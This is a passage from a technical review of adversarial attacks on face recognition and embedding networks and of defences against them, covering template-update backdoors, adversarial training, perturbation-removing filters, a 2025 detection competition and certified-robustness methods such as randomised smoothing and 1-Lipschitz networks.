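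If the system averages n earlier samples, each new sample at the limit θ moves the average by θ / (n + 1). If Anna had ten photos on file instead of one, Boris would need ten altered samples instead of two, and more if she kept using the system between his attempts. A system that stores each accepted sample as a separate anchor is weaker, because Boris's first sample, at 55 degrees, would be close enough to his own face to let him in.

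The glasses already get Boris past the check once, and this attack lets him keep that access. Giulio Lovisotto, Simon Eberz and Ivan Martinovic studied it in *Biometric Backdoors* (2019). Their attacker had no digital access to the sensor and didn't know the victim's stored template. The attacker prepared a series of samples intermediate between their own face and the victim's. When the attacker knew the network, the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to insert a sample. With perturbations transferred from a substitute network, it succeeded in about 15% of cases.

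They also proposed detecting attacks by the direction in which the embedding moves. Genuine changes in lighting, expression and pose move it in varying directions, but an attacker has to keep moving it towards one face. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks after two inserted samples, although it had an equal error rate of 7% to 14% when genuine changes also had a consistent direction. In the example above, two samples are already enough for the attack to succeed, so the check would have to run before each update takes effect. An operator can also keep the original enrolment photo and refuse any update that differs too much from it, but people would then have to enrol again as they age.

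## Training embeddings to resist perturbations, from 2020

By 2018, adversarial training was the one defence for image classifiers that still helped when the attacker knew all about it. It attacks a network's training images while the network is learning and trains the network on the results. When researchers applied it directly to the triplet loss, the network often stopped telling images apart at all. The method had seemed likely to protect face networks with few changes, because they also learn from labelled photos.

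For a classifier, the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard solves this problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

Here θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct class of image x. The inner search is for the worst perturbation within the budget, usually using a few steps of PGD. The outer search adjusts the parameters so that this perturbation does little harm.

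### A loss with no fixed target

An embedding network trained with the triplet loss has no fixed label y to train against, as a classifier does. Ke (2025) points out in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* that the centre of a class's embeddings is in effect its label, and that this centre keeps moving until training ends.

The loss for one image also depends on the others in its batch, the group of images that the network processes before each update. Panum and colleagues used batches of 112 images, two from each class. Each image then has one other image from its own class and 110 from other classes, which gives 112 × 110 = 12,320 possible triplets. Each image belongs to 330 of these, so altering it can change the loss in all of them, and can also change which perturbation would be worst for the other images.

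### A first attempt on faces, 2019

Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, avoided most of this by keeping ArcFace's classification loss and adding a term for attacked photos. For a photo s of one person and a photo t of another, they searched for the perturbation δ that brings the embedding of s closest to that of t. The added term is:

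R = max(0, m + ‖f(s + δ) − f(s)‖² − ‖f(s + δ) − f(t)‖²)

The loss is zero once the attacked photo's squared distance to its own original is at least m less than its squared distance to the target. Fine-tuning already trained face networks with this loss usually took no more than three passes through the data.

To test the result, they tried to make all 13,233 photos in Labeled Faces in the Wild match each of five chosen people, at a threshold that accepts 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with about 12 steps and a budget of 10 grey levels.

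| Training photos | ArcFace only | With attacked photos | With the added term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CASIA-WebFace | 100% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 100% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| MS1M | 100% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

When perturbations were limited to 5 grey levels, the added term cut the attack success rate to between 3.5% and 7.9%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points on unaltered photos and 0.8 on videos.

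The method did much worse in a later test. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, attacked a network trained with it, using PGD and full knowledge of the defence. The equal error rate was 98.1%, barely better than the 99.7% of an undefended network. One likely reason is that their attack also included dodging, whereas the 2019 training used only impersonation. Their copy of the network may also have been poor, because its equal error rate on unaltered photos was 2.6%, far worse than Zhong and Deng's accuracy of about 99.5% would suggest.

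Ordinary adversarial training has done better against attackers who see only scores. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* tested adversarially trained versions of ArcFace and CosFace against ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from a system's scores. ZOO succeeded less than 4% of the time.

### Panum and colleagues' three formulations, 2021

Panum and colleagues worked with losses that compare samples directly, and wrote the training problem in three ways. The most literal version, which they call computationally prohibitive, perturbs all the training images jointly to make the total loss as large as possible. On the product photos, each update would require a joint attack on about 60,000 images, and developers could no longer select useful pairs or triplets as they normally do.

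Another version attacks each pair or triplet separately and alters only one of its members:

minimise over θ the average over (x, p, n) of: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x, p + δ, n)

This fits ordinary training because each triplet needs only its own small search. Panum and colleagues perturbed the positive, p, because training can become unstable when distances to negatives get too small. Moving p changes only its distance from x, whereas moving the negative, n, could bring it right next to x, and moving x would change both distances.

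The remaining version leaves the triplets alone and adds a penalty on how far an attack can move each embedding:

λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

This penalty matches the geometry most directly, because a label can't change while its embedding moves less than half the margin. However, the search used to compute the penalty finds a large movement but may miss the largest, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee that the largest movement is small.

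The experiments used perturbed positives, made with a one-step attack that takes little compute during training and with five steps of PGD in the tests. The table gives the share of images that got the right label from the nearest anchor, for the contrastive loss and a perturbation budget of about 2.5 grey levels.

| Images | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
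| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 59.1% | 58.2% | 3.9% | 20.3% |
| Cars | 74.0% | 72.1% | 1.4% | 35.7% |
| Products | 71.8% | 66.7% | 0.7% | 53.6% |
| Web pages | 78.2% | 76.8% | 35.7% | 56.7% |

On products, accuracy under attack rose from 0.7% to 53.6%, while accuracy on unaltered photos fell by 5.1 points. With the triplet loss, accuracy under attack rose less, from 0.2% to 39.3%.

The attacker in these tests had access to the defended network, as a proper test requires, but used the same weak five-step attack as against the undefended networks. This attack was also similar to the one used to train the defended network. Accuracy under the best possible attack is therefore lower than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

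### Why a strong attack can ruin the training

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, found that training a network directly against a stronger attack does not make it more robust but causes collapse, in which the network stops separating images.

When attacks are too strong to resist, a network trained with the triplet loss can lower its loss by collapsing, which means giving every image the same embedding. Embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart. If an attack succeeds completely, the positive ends up 2 away from x and the negative ends up at the same point as x, so the loss with a margin of 0.2 is 2 − 0 + 0.2 = 2.2. A collapsed network has a loss of 0 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 whatever the attacker does.

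Zhou and colleagues instead trained the network on an attack that pulls the positive and negative towards each other, so that it learns to separate them again. By their combined robustness score, this was 60% to 540% better than their earlier method, which trained on whichever perturbation moved an embedding farthest.

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, controlled the strength of the attack instead. They defined the hardness of a triplet as:

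H = ‖f(x) − f(p)‖ − ‖f(x) − f(n)‖

Hardness ranges from −2 to 2, and the triplet loss is zero when hardness is −0.2 or below. The attack raises a triplet's hardness to a chosen level and then stops. Setting that level to the triplet's existing hardness gives ordinary training, and setting it to 2 gives the full attack.

The useful range was narrow. Zhou and Patel tried 25 combinations of starting triplets and target levels on the bird photos, and 10 collapsed. Another 12 scored 6.2 or less for robustness, on a measure that combines several kinds of attack. Only two scored above 14. The more robust of the two scored 35.1, but it labelled only 27.0% of unaltered birds correctly, compared with 53.9% for a combination that barely increased the triplets' difficulty.

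They therefore strengthen the attack gradually during training. The target level starts near −0.2 while the loss is high and rises towards 0 as the network improves. At 0, the positive and the negative are equally far from x. According to the 2022 supplement to *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness*, this gave 38.0% accuracy on unaltered bird images and a robustness score of 32.4. A version with stronger attacks had a robustness score of 36.1 but labelled only 34.8% of unaltered images correctly.

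This is better evidence than a five-step test, because the attacks had full access to the network and used 32 steps. It also suggests that Panum and colleagues lost only 0.9 points on birds partly because they trained against small changes. Zhou and Patel trained against changes of up to 8 grey levels and lost about 16 points. The two groups used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

### When the attacker can alter both samples

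Some systems have no anchors. A photo app, for example, may group thousands of unlabelled faces by comparing them with one another, which is called clustering. Ke notes that an attacker can then alter both images in a comparison, whereas a system with a stored gallery normally fixes one of them in advance.

If each embedding can move by a distance t, the triangle inequality implies that the distance between two altered images can change by up to 2t. An image is guaranteed to stay closer to its own group's example than to a wrong one only while 4t is less than the margin g, so the safe movement is g/4 instead of g/2. The same limit applies if someone altered the gallery photos before enrolment.

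Ke's defence trains several networks together, each on a different part of the data. The attacks during training target the whole group, and each network learns from them. At the end the networks vote. These are the shares of images whose nearest neighbour had the right label, with attacks of ten steps and up to 8 grey levels:

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
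| Birds | Ordinary | 53.3% | 7.2% |
| Birds | Adversarial, one network | 53.2% | 18.0% |
| Birds | Adversarial, group | 52.8% | 24.0% |
| Cars | Ordinary | 51.4% | 5.5% |
| Cars | Adversarial, one network | 40.0% | 14.2% |
| Cars | Adversarial, group | 54.7% | 22.8% |

The defence helps, but about three quarters of attacked images still get the wrong neighbour. Clustering improved less. A standard measure of agreement between the clusters and the true classes was 60.0 for unaltered bird images, 31.0 under attack, and 38.0 under attack with the defence.

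Ke chose voting partly because an attacker can't compute gradients through a vote. This is weak protection, because an attacker who knows about the vote can attack the average of the networks instead. But each network was also more robust on its own than the alternatives.

### Cleaning the photo before recognition

A customer who buys face recognition as a sealed product cannot retrain it. Ren and colleagues instead designed a filter, which they call perturbation inactivation, that removes the perturbation before the photo reaches the recogniser.

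The filter uses the same method as eigenfaces and rebuilds each photo from a selection of face patterns:

x′ = B Bᵀ(x − x̄) + x̄

Here x̄ is the average face and the columns of B are the selected patterns. Any part of the perturbation that these patterns can't express disappears. Using only the 200 strongest patterns removes a lot of the perturbation but also much of the face, while using 2,000 keeps the face and most of the perturbation. Ren and colleagues trained a second network to choose from 2,500 patterns separately for each photo. They trained it on photos with random noise, without using any attacks.

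They tested each defence against attackers who computed perturbations without knowing about the defence, and against attackers who designed perturbations to defeat the defended system. The table gives equal error rates on Labeled Faces in the Wild under PGD.

| Defence | Unaltered photos | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.44% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| The 200 strongest patterns | 9.06% | 22.9% | 93.2% |
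| MagNet, an earlier filter | 1.52% | 46.1% | 98.7% |
| Perturbation inactivation | 1.95% | 29.8% | 63.3% |

The crude filter with 200 patterns did better than the trained one against an unaware attacker but failed almost completely against an aware one. The trained filter resisted the aware attacker best, but its rate of 63.3% was still worse than guessing, and the rate rose to 88.4% when the attacker took 100 steps.

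Ren and colleagues also checked whether their filter only seemed to work because it confused the attacker's gradients, which can make a defence look strong until someone finds a way round the confusion. Warning signs include a single large step working better than many small ones, and perturbations borrowed from a different network working better than those computed on the defended system. The filter showed neither sign, and a substitute gradient designed to get round such confusion raised the error rate only from 63.3% to 68.2%, so the filter gives some real resistance, though not enough.

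The filter did much better against a printed pattern on the forehead. The pattern made an undefended network match 74.4% of 1,000 people with the target. With the filter, this fell to 2.4% when attackers didn't know about the filter and 7.2% when they did. The sticker covers a small part of the face, so the attacker has less freedom to find a pattern that survives the rebuilding.

The filter also helped commercial services that Ren and colleagues couldn't modify. They cleaned the published TALFW photos before submitting them to Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the services recognised 3% to 5% of the genuine pairs without the filter and 40% to 69% with it. But the perturbations were made before the filter existed, so the test doesn't show how well the filter works against an attacker who prepares for it.

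### The 2025 competition

A system can also detect an attacked photo and ask for another, which leaves the recogniser unchanged. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) describes FaceGuard, a separate module that detects and cleans attacked photos, and reports that its detection accuracy is high. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) organised the best independent comparison, a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), and reported it in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*.

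The competition had two tracks. In the detection track, entrants had to tell attacked photos from clean ones. In the resilience track, they had to recognise people despite the attacks. For training, the organisers supplied celebrity and web photos altered by ten methods, most of them based on gradients.

The final test used 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 pairs of strangers, with good-quality photos similar to those on visas. The organisers made 44,000 evasion attempts with four methods and 220,000 impersonation attempts with two. One of the four methods, which puts the perturbation in small patches, had been in the training set. They had withheld the other three:

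- a gradient attack that works on copies of the photo at several scales
- a grid of black lines over the face
- changes to the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leave visible marks

The grid and the bit changes are plainly visible and don't depend on any network, so they test resistance to damaged pictures more than to small perturbations.

These are the detection results:

| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean photos wrongly flagged |
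| --- | --- | --- |
| BioLab, first entry (winner) | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

BioLab's small network learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately, then added up the scores for each. Team-Roma's detector was almost perfect against most attacks but much weaker against the grid.

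As with morph detectors, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 1 photo in 10,000 were an attack, the winning detector would flag about 350 clean photos for each attack it caught, and Team-Roma's would flag about 47.

In the resilience track, the organisers scored each entry by multiplying the share of attacks that failed by one minus the equal error rate under attack. Team-Roma won with 0.512. Two entries by Gradient Ascent scored 0.424 and 0.419, and SaeidUCC scored 0.239. The winning system was FaceNet with a blur applied to each photo. Gradient Ascent used a large image-restoration network instead. The next table shows how often attacks succeeded against the best entry from each of these two teams.

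| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion, grid | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Evasion, bit changes | 81.8% | 100% |
| Evasion, patches | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| Evasion, several scales | 14.0% | 20.8% |
| Impersonation, patches | 19.8% | 13.9% |
| Impersonation, several scales | 6.1% | 10.9% |

Much of Team-Roma's lead came from better recognition of clean photos, with an equal error rate of 4.1% compared with 12.9%. Gradient Ascent resisted the patch attacks better. SaeidUCC used adversarial training and came last, but this is poor evidence against adversarial training because SaeidUCC could hardly recognise people even before any attack, with an equal error rate of 39%.

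None of the attackers in this competition knew about the defences. The organisers computed the gradient attacks on a public version of ArcFace and gave everyone the same altered photos. An attacker who expected a blur could include it in the computation, as LowKey does for cloaked photos. Zhong and Deng warn that detectors also break easily once the attacker knows the method, and cite a 2017 study in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten of them. The scores therefore measure how well the entries stop attacks prepared for another system. That protection is still useful against a criminal who downloads a ready-made tool.

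### The price on ordinary photos

Newer methods of training for robustness still reduce accuracy on unaltered images, but by less. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) applies adversarial training to networks that identify a place from the nearest stored photo. On one network, the method reached 47.3% accuracy under attack and lost 4.6 points on unaltered photos. Plain adversarial training did better under attack only by losing 14.3 points on unaltered photos. Ordinary classifiers show a similar loss. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust networks for the ImageNet photo collection scored 50% to 84% on unaltered images, compared with 93.6% for the reference network.

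For faces, the drawback that matters is how many genuine users the system rejects at a strict threshold, and the defence studies above don't measure this. Ren and colleagues and *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* both report equal error rates instead. An equal error rate of 1.95% means the system accepts about 1 in 51 strangers, nearly 20,000 times the one-in-a-million rate in NIST's strictest one-to-one tests.

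These figures do set a lower limit on missed genuine pairs, because a stricter threshold can only reject more of them. On the same photos, at a false match rate of one in a million, perturbation inactivation must miss at least 1.95% of genuine pairs, and Team-Roma's blurred system at least 4.1%. The adversarially trained networks in Yang and colleagues' *RobFR* were about 91% accurate at their best threshold, with equal numbers of genuine and stranger pairs, so their two error rates add up to about 18% or more at any threshold. When false matches are nearly zero, almost all of that error must be missed genuine pairs. The best algorithm in NIST's October 2026 results missed 0.14% of genuine pairs when comparing visa photos with border photos.

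The true loss of accuracy could be much larger than these limits. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) tested an undefended ArcFace network on 150,000 people after removing anyone found in its training photos. The network missed 6.6% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, 18.5% at one in a million and 45.4% at one in 100 million. A defence that makes genuine pairs slightly less similar would push more of them below a threshold that many already barely pass.

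The loss of accuracy on unaltered photos can be larger with side views. When Ren and colleagues built their patterns from mostly frontal photos and then compared frontal with profile views, the filter raised the equal error rate from 3.3% to 20.3%.

Measuring the loss in accuracy properly would take a larger test. *Contamination at the Operating Point* uses the rule that a test should contain enough pairs of strangers to expect at least ten false matches. At a false match rate of one in a million, that means 10 million pairs, but the standard test on Labeled Faces in the Wild has 3,000.

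## Proving that the nearest anchor cannot change, from 2022

Filters and adversarial training made face networks harder to fool, but nobody could say how much harder, because tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to run. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade-long pattern in which a defence stopped the known attacks, and then a stronger or better-tuned attack weakened it.

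Some researchers therefore looked for proofs of a certified radius, a perturbation size below which no attack, known or unknown, can change the predicted label. By 2019 a method existed for producing such proofs for large image classifiers, so it was natural to hope that it would also work for face systems.

### Why the proof for classifiers doesn't fit

The method, called randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, and has the network classify them all. The result is the label that most copies receive. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ per colour value, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p. Then no perturbation of Euclidean length less than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour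 values run from 0 to 1, and p = 99%, this length, called the certified radius, is 0.58.

The software cannot count how often each embedding occurs, because two noisy copies of a photo almost never produce the same 512 numbers. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds that a face network also lacks the class scores that most certificates rely on, because it has to compare people it never trained on.

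In principle, an operator could turn the nearest-anchor rule back into a vote by finding the nearest anchor to each noisy copy and counting it as one vote. The classifier's proof would then apply. But with 100,000 copies, one search of the gallery would become 100,000 searches, and the system would have to recount the vote whenever somebody enrolled.

### Averaging instead of voting

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) replaced the vote with an average. The smoothed embedding s(x) is the average of f(x + z) over random noise z, where f is the original network. The system smooths its anchors the same way, then looks for the one nearest to s(x) as usual.

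The average moves slowly even if f itself is very sensitive. Think of the noisy copies of a photo x as a cloud of images, and of the noisy copies of the altered photo x + δ as a second cloud. If δ is short compared with the noise, the clouds mostly overlap. The network receives the same images in the overlap, so that part contributes equally to both averages. Only the share outside the overlap, 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, can make a difference. If no embedding is longer than F, then:

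‖s(x + δ) − s(x)‖ ≤ 2F (2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1)

The label can't change while the embedding moves less than half the margin. Setting the right-hand side equal to half the margin and solving for the length of δ gives the certified radius:

r = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F))

- r is the certified radius, measured as the Euclidean length of the perturbation.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value.
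- d is the probe's margin, calculated from the smoothed embeddings.
- F is the greatest length an embedding can have, which is 1 in most face systems.

If F = 1, σ = 0.25 and d = 0.4, then d/(8F) is 0.05, Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.1257, and r is 2 × 0.25 × 0.1257 ≈ 0.063. As a check, a perturbation of length r leaves 90% of the two clouds overlapping. The other 10% can move the average by at most 2 × 0.10 = 0.2, which is half the margin.

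A better network can't raise the radius indefinitely. By the triangle inequality, the margin is at most the distance between the two anchors, which is at most 2F because each embedding has length at most F. With a margin of 2F, the formula gives a radius of 2σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 1.35σ.

The table converts some radii into the average change per colour value if the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over a 112 by 112 pixel face crop.

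| Margin d | Radius, σ = 0.25 | Grey levels per value | Radius, σ = 1 | Grey levels per value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 2.0 (the limit) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 1.35 | 1.77 |

The radius of 0.063 in the worked example therefore covers a change of less than a tenth of a grey level per colour value when spread evenly across the image. In a saved file, a value can only change by whole grey levels, and the certificate covers one-level changes to up to 256 of the 37,632 values. Half of the impersonation attacks on ArcFace in *RobFR* succeeded with changes of at most 1.2 grey levels per value. Changing every value by 1.2 levels gives a perturbation of length 0.91, more than 14 times the certified radius.

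More noise gives a larger radius for the same margin, but it also obscures the face, which usually reduces the margin. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels per pixel, and its typical length across a face crop is about 48, roughly 770 times the certified radius. Wu and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments. Weak noise allowed many images to be certified at small radii but none at large ones. Stronger noise made larger radii possible, but the network recognised fewer images overall. Training the network on noisy images helped in every setting they tried.

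### A hundred thousand copies of each image

Nobody can average over infinitely many noisy copies, so RetrievalGuard uses n copies and subtracts a safety allowance from the measured margin:

4F √( 8 ln(4(k + 1)/α) / (3n) )

Here k is the number of values in the embedding and α is the accepted probability that the certificate is wrong. Wu and colleagues used k = 128, α = 1% and n = 100,000, which gives an allowance of 0.068. Subtracting this allowance reduces a measured margin of 0.4 to 0.332, and the radius in the example falls from 0.063 to 0.052. With 10,000 copies, the allowance is 0.215 and the radius is 0.029.

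The allowance grows slowly with the size of the embedding, reaching 0.072 for 512 numbers. It also grows slowly as the error probability, α, shrinks. At an airport with 20,000 passengers a day, an α of 1% would permit up to 200 wrong certificates daily. Reducing α to one in a million raises the allowance to just 0.093.

The computing time is a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues needed about three minutes per image on a Tesla P40, a graphics processor that was already several years old. At that speed, smoothing a gallery of a million anchors would take one processor nearly six years. The operator would have to do that only once, but each traveller's image at the gate would also need 100,000 passes through the network, compared with one for an ordinary comparison. Newer processors are much faster, but they would still have to make the extra passes.

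The experiments used photos of products, birds and cars, not faces. For each radius, Wu and colleagues plotted the share of images that got the right label and had a certified radius at least that large. Among product images with a correct nearest neighbour, 14% had margins too small to certify at all with 10,000 copies, and about 4% with 100,000. Using a million copies improved the results only slightly further.

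### Certificates for a few examples per class

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar certificate for few-shot learning, where a system has to recognise new classes from a handful of examples. The system averages the embeddings of each class's examples into one prototype and labels a new image by the nearest prototype, much like a face system that averages each person's photos into one anchor.

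They also average noisy copies, but they use the exact distance from the smoothed embedding to the boundary instead of half the margin:

r = D / L, with L = √(2/(πσ²)) ≈ 0.80/σ

D is the boundary distance derived earlier for two anchors, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed network when all the original embeddings have length 1. Suppose that after smoothing, Anna's probe has the same distances to the two anchors as in the first example, where the cosine similarities were 0.62 and 0.31 and the anchors were at right angles. At σ = 0.25, RetrievalGuard's formula certifies a radius of 0.048, and Pautov and colleagues' certifies 0.069. The second radius is larger because of the boundary distance. Pautov and colleagues' bound on the embedding's movement is slightly looser than RetrievalGuard's, but this reduces the radius by at most 8%.

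The published formula for D and the pseudocode both square the distance between the prototypes in the denominator, but Pautov and colleagues' own derivation leads to the unsquared distance. Anyone who implements the method should check this, because the error makes the formula overstate the safe distance when the two prototypes are less than 1 apart.

An average over a finite number of copies contains random error, which makes its squared distance from a prototype too large on average. To avoid this, Pautov and colleagues compute two independent averages, subtract the prototype from each, and take the dot product of the two differences. Because the errors in the two averages are independent, they cancel on average, and the expected value of the dot product is exactly the true squared distance.

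They also choose the number of copies separately for each image. In the standard setting, the algorithm starts with 1,000 copies and adds more until it can determine which prototype is nearest, or stops at 500,000 without an answer. Most images needed fewer than 10,000. On birds, certification took an average of 0.044 seconds per image starting with 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds starting with 100,000. This is far quicker than RetrievalGuard, but the network was much smaller and the processor newer. The algorithm found no answer for 1.2% to 3.8% of images, depending on the collection and the settings.

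A face gallery would weaken the statistical guarantee, because the algorithm's chance of error can be as high as K times α, where K is the number of classes, here the people in the gallery. With α = 0.001, that bound reaches 1 at 1,000 people, and the guarantee becomes meaningless. The operator would have to choose a much smaller α, which again requires more copies, though the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

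Pautov and colleagues also attacked their smoothed networks with 20 steps of PGD, using the gradient averaged over the noisy copies. The networks still did well, so they may resist perturbations beyond the certified radius, but certificates were meant to replace this kind of evidence.

*Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2024) extends the approach to voices. It sets the radius for embeddings beside the one that classifiers get from class probabilities, and computes the radius from the smoothed embedding and the stored vectors of two enrolled speakers. The two kinds of certificate are closer than they look. If all that matters is whether an embedding is nearer to anchor a or anchor b, the system needs only one number, the embedding's coordinate along the line joining them. For anchors of length 1, this coordinate equals the boundary distance D and lies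 between −1 and 1, so the proof for classifiers applies to it and gives:

r = σ Φ⁻¹((1 + D)/2)

This formula is not capped at 1.35σ, but it changes the result little at realistic margins. For D = 0.2 and σ = 0.25, it again gives 0.063. For D = 0.7, it gives 1.04σ, compared with 0.88σ from D / L.

### Networks that cannot stretch their input

Smoothing takes thousands of passes because the original network's Lipschitz constant is unknown, and measuring it for a trained face system is extremely time-consuming, as Zhang and Sun (2025) note in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*. The alternative is to build a 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant can't exceed 1.

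A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and it can't stretch a change in that input by more than the matrix's largest singular value. If the developer keeps that value at 1 or below in every layer, and uses activation functions that don't stretch changes either, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The developer can penalise layers that stretch, which only approximately enforces the limit, compute the matrices from free parameters with a formula that always gives a permitted matrix, or use a training algorithm that moves only among permitted matrices. With the limit enforced, a certificate takes one pass through the network and no random sampling, so it has no failure probability α.

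*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) had already used such a network to certify a nearest-neighbour rule. But face systems also scale every embedding to length 1, which breaks the limit. Two vectors of length 0.01 that are 0.01 apart point in directions 60 degrees apart, so after scaling they are 1 apart, a hundred times the original distance.

Paik and colleagues proved that a 1-Lipschitz network is enough for a certificate even when its output, the feature vector, is then scaled. They call it the first certificate for open-set face recognition. The certified radius is proportional to the length of the feature vector before scaling.

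The geometry explains why the length matters. If the feature vector has length ρ, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can move its tip by at most ‖δ‖. Seen from the origin, the largest change in direction is the angle whose sine is ‖δ‖/ρ, so a long vector turns less than a short one. Suppose the probe is at an angle θ from the anchor and the system accepts anything up to an angle τ. An accepted probe then stays accepted as long as:

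‖δ‖ < ρ sin(τ − θ)

For a rejected stranger, the radius is ρ sin(θ − τ). Both expressions hold when θ and τ differ by no more than 90 degrees. The table gives the radii at two thresholds used earlier, for a genuine probe with cosine similarity 0.62 and for a stranger at a right angle to the anchor.

| Cosine threshold | Genuine user stays accepted | Stranger stays rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.28 | up to 0.38ρ | up to 0.28ρ |
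| 0.52 | up to 0.12ρ | up to 0.52ρ |

A strict threshold again favours dodging over impersonation. The network would need a feature vector of length 16 at the loose threshold, and about 50 at the strict one, to protect the genuine user against a change of 8 grey levels in every colour value.

Ordinary face training does not encourage the network to produce long vectors. ArcFace's loss, for example, depends only on their direction. This is probably why Paik and colleagues got very small radii when they applied a Lipschitz training method to typical face recognition systems. They proposed a different training method that gave larger radii, and tested it in a proof-of-concept implementation. A follow-up article, *Toward Certifiably Robust Face Recognition: Analyses and Improvements*, appeared in an IEEE biometrics journal in December 2025.

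The useful length of the vectors is also limited. If two strangers' feature vectors both have length ρ and are at right angles, their tips are √2ρ apart. A 1-Lipschitz network can't place them farther apart than the photos themselves, so ρ can't exceed the distance between the photos divided by √2. This limit is lower for two similar-looking people photographed in the same lighting than for two people who look nothing alike.

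### Larger networks in 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) showed in *LipNeXt* that making 1-Lipschitz networks bigger can improve their accuracy. They trained networks with one and two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. For years, the main complaint about these networks had been that they weren't accurate enough and that making them bigger soon stopped helping.

Their design avoids the heavy calculations that had limited larger models. Its matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. It mixes information between neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some values one position sideways, up or down, which also preserves length. The activation function replaces some values with their absolute values.

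These are the results of the two-billion-parameter design on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius.

| Certified radius | Right label, unaltered | Right label and certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, the best earlier 1-Lipschitz network in their comparison had certified 14.2%. Spread evenly over a face crop, a perturbation of radius 36/255 would change each colour value by 0.19 grey levels, and one of radius 1 by about 1.3. Half of the attacks on ordinary face networks succeed at roughly the second size, so certification at radius 1 would be useful protection, but the model certified for it mislabels 59% of unaltered photos.

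Certified accuracy was still rising with network size. In a smaller test by Hu and colleagues on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised the certified share at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers made no real difference.

A face recognition developer could remove the final classification layer from such a network and use the remaining output as a feature vector, and Paik and colleagues' theorem would apply. Hu and colleagues tested only classification, so their results don't show how accurate the network would be on faces. Sorting photos into 1,000 varied categories is a different task from deciding whether two portraits show the same person at a false match rate of one in a million.

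Several recent face networks, including TransFace and ViT-KPRPE, are transformers, whose standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitutes with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing works with any network design, so operators can still use it with a transformer.

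### Glasses, pose and new faces

At a boarding gate, a certificate would apply to the image the system receives, because the system never sees the original. If that image has a certified radius of 0.063, every image within 0.063 of it gets the same label. An attacker who changed the photo by less than that has gained nothing, because the unaltered photo would have received the same label. But a much larger change may have moved the image deep into Boris's region, where the certified radius is large. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

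Patterned glasses are a much larger change. The frames in the 2016 experiments covered about 6.5% of the face image, or roughly 2,450 of the 37,632 colour values in a standard crop. If the frames changed each of these values by 100 grey levels, the perturbation would have a length of about 19. That is about 300 times the radius in the worked example and 19 times the larger of the two radii that Hu and colleagues used. Turning the head or changing the lighting also alters many pixels by large amounts, although a person may hardly notice.

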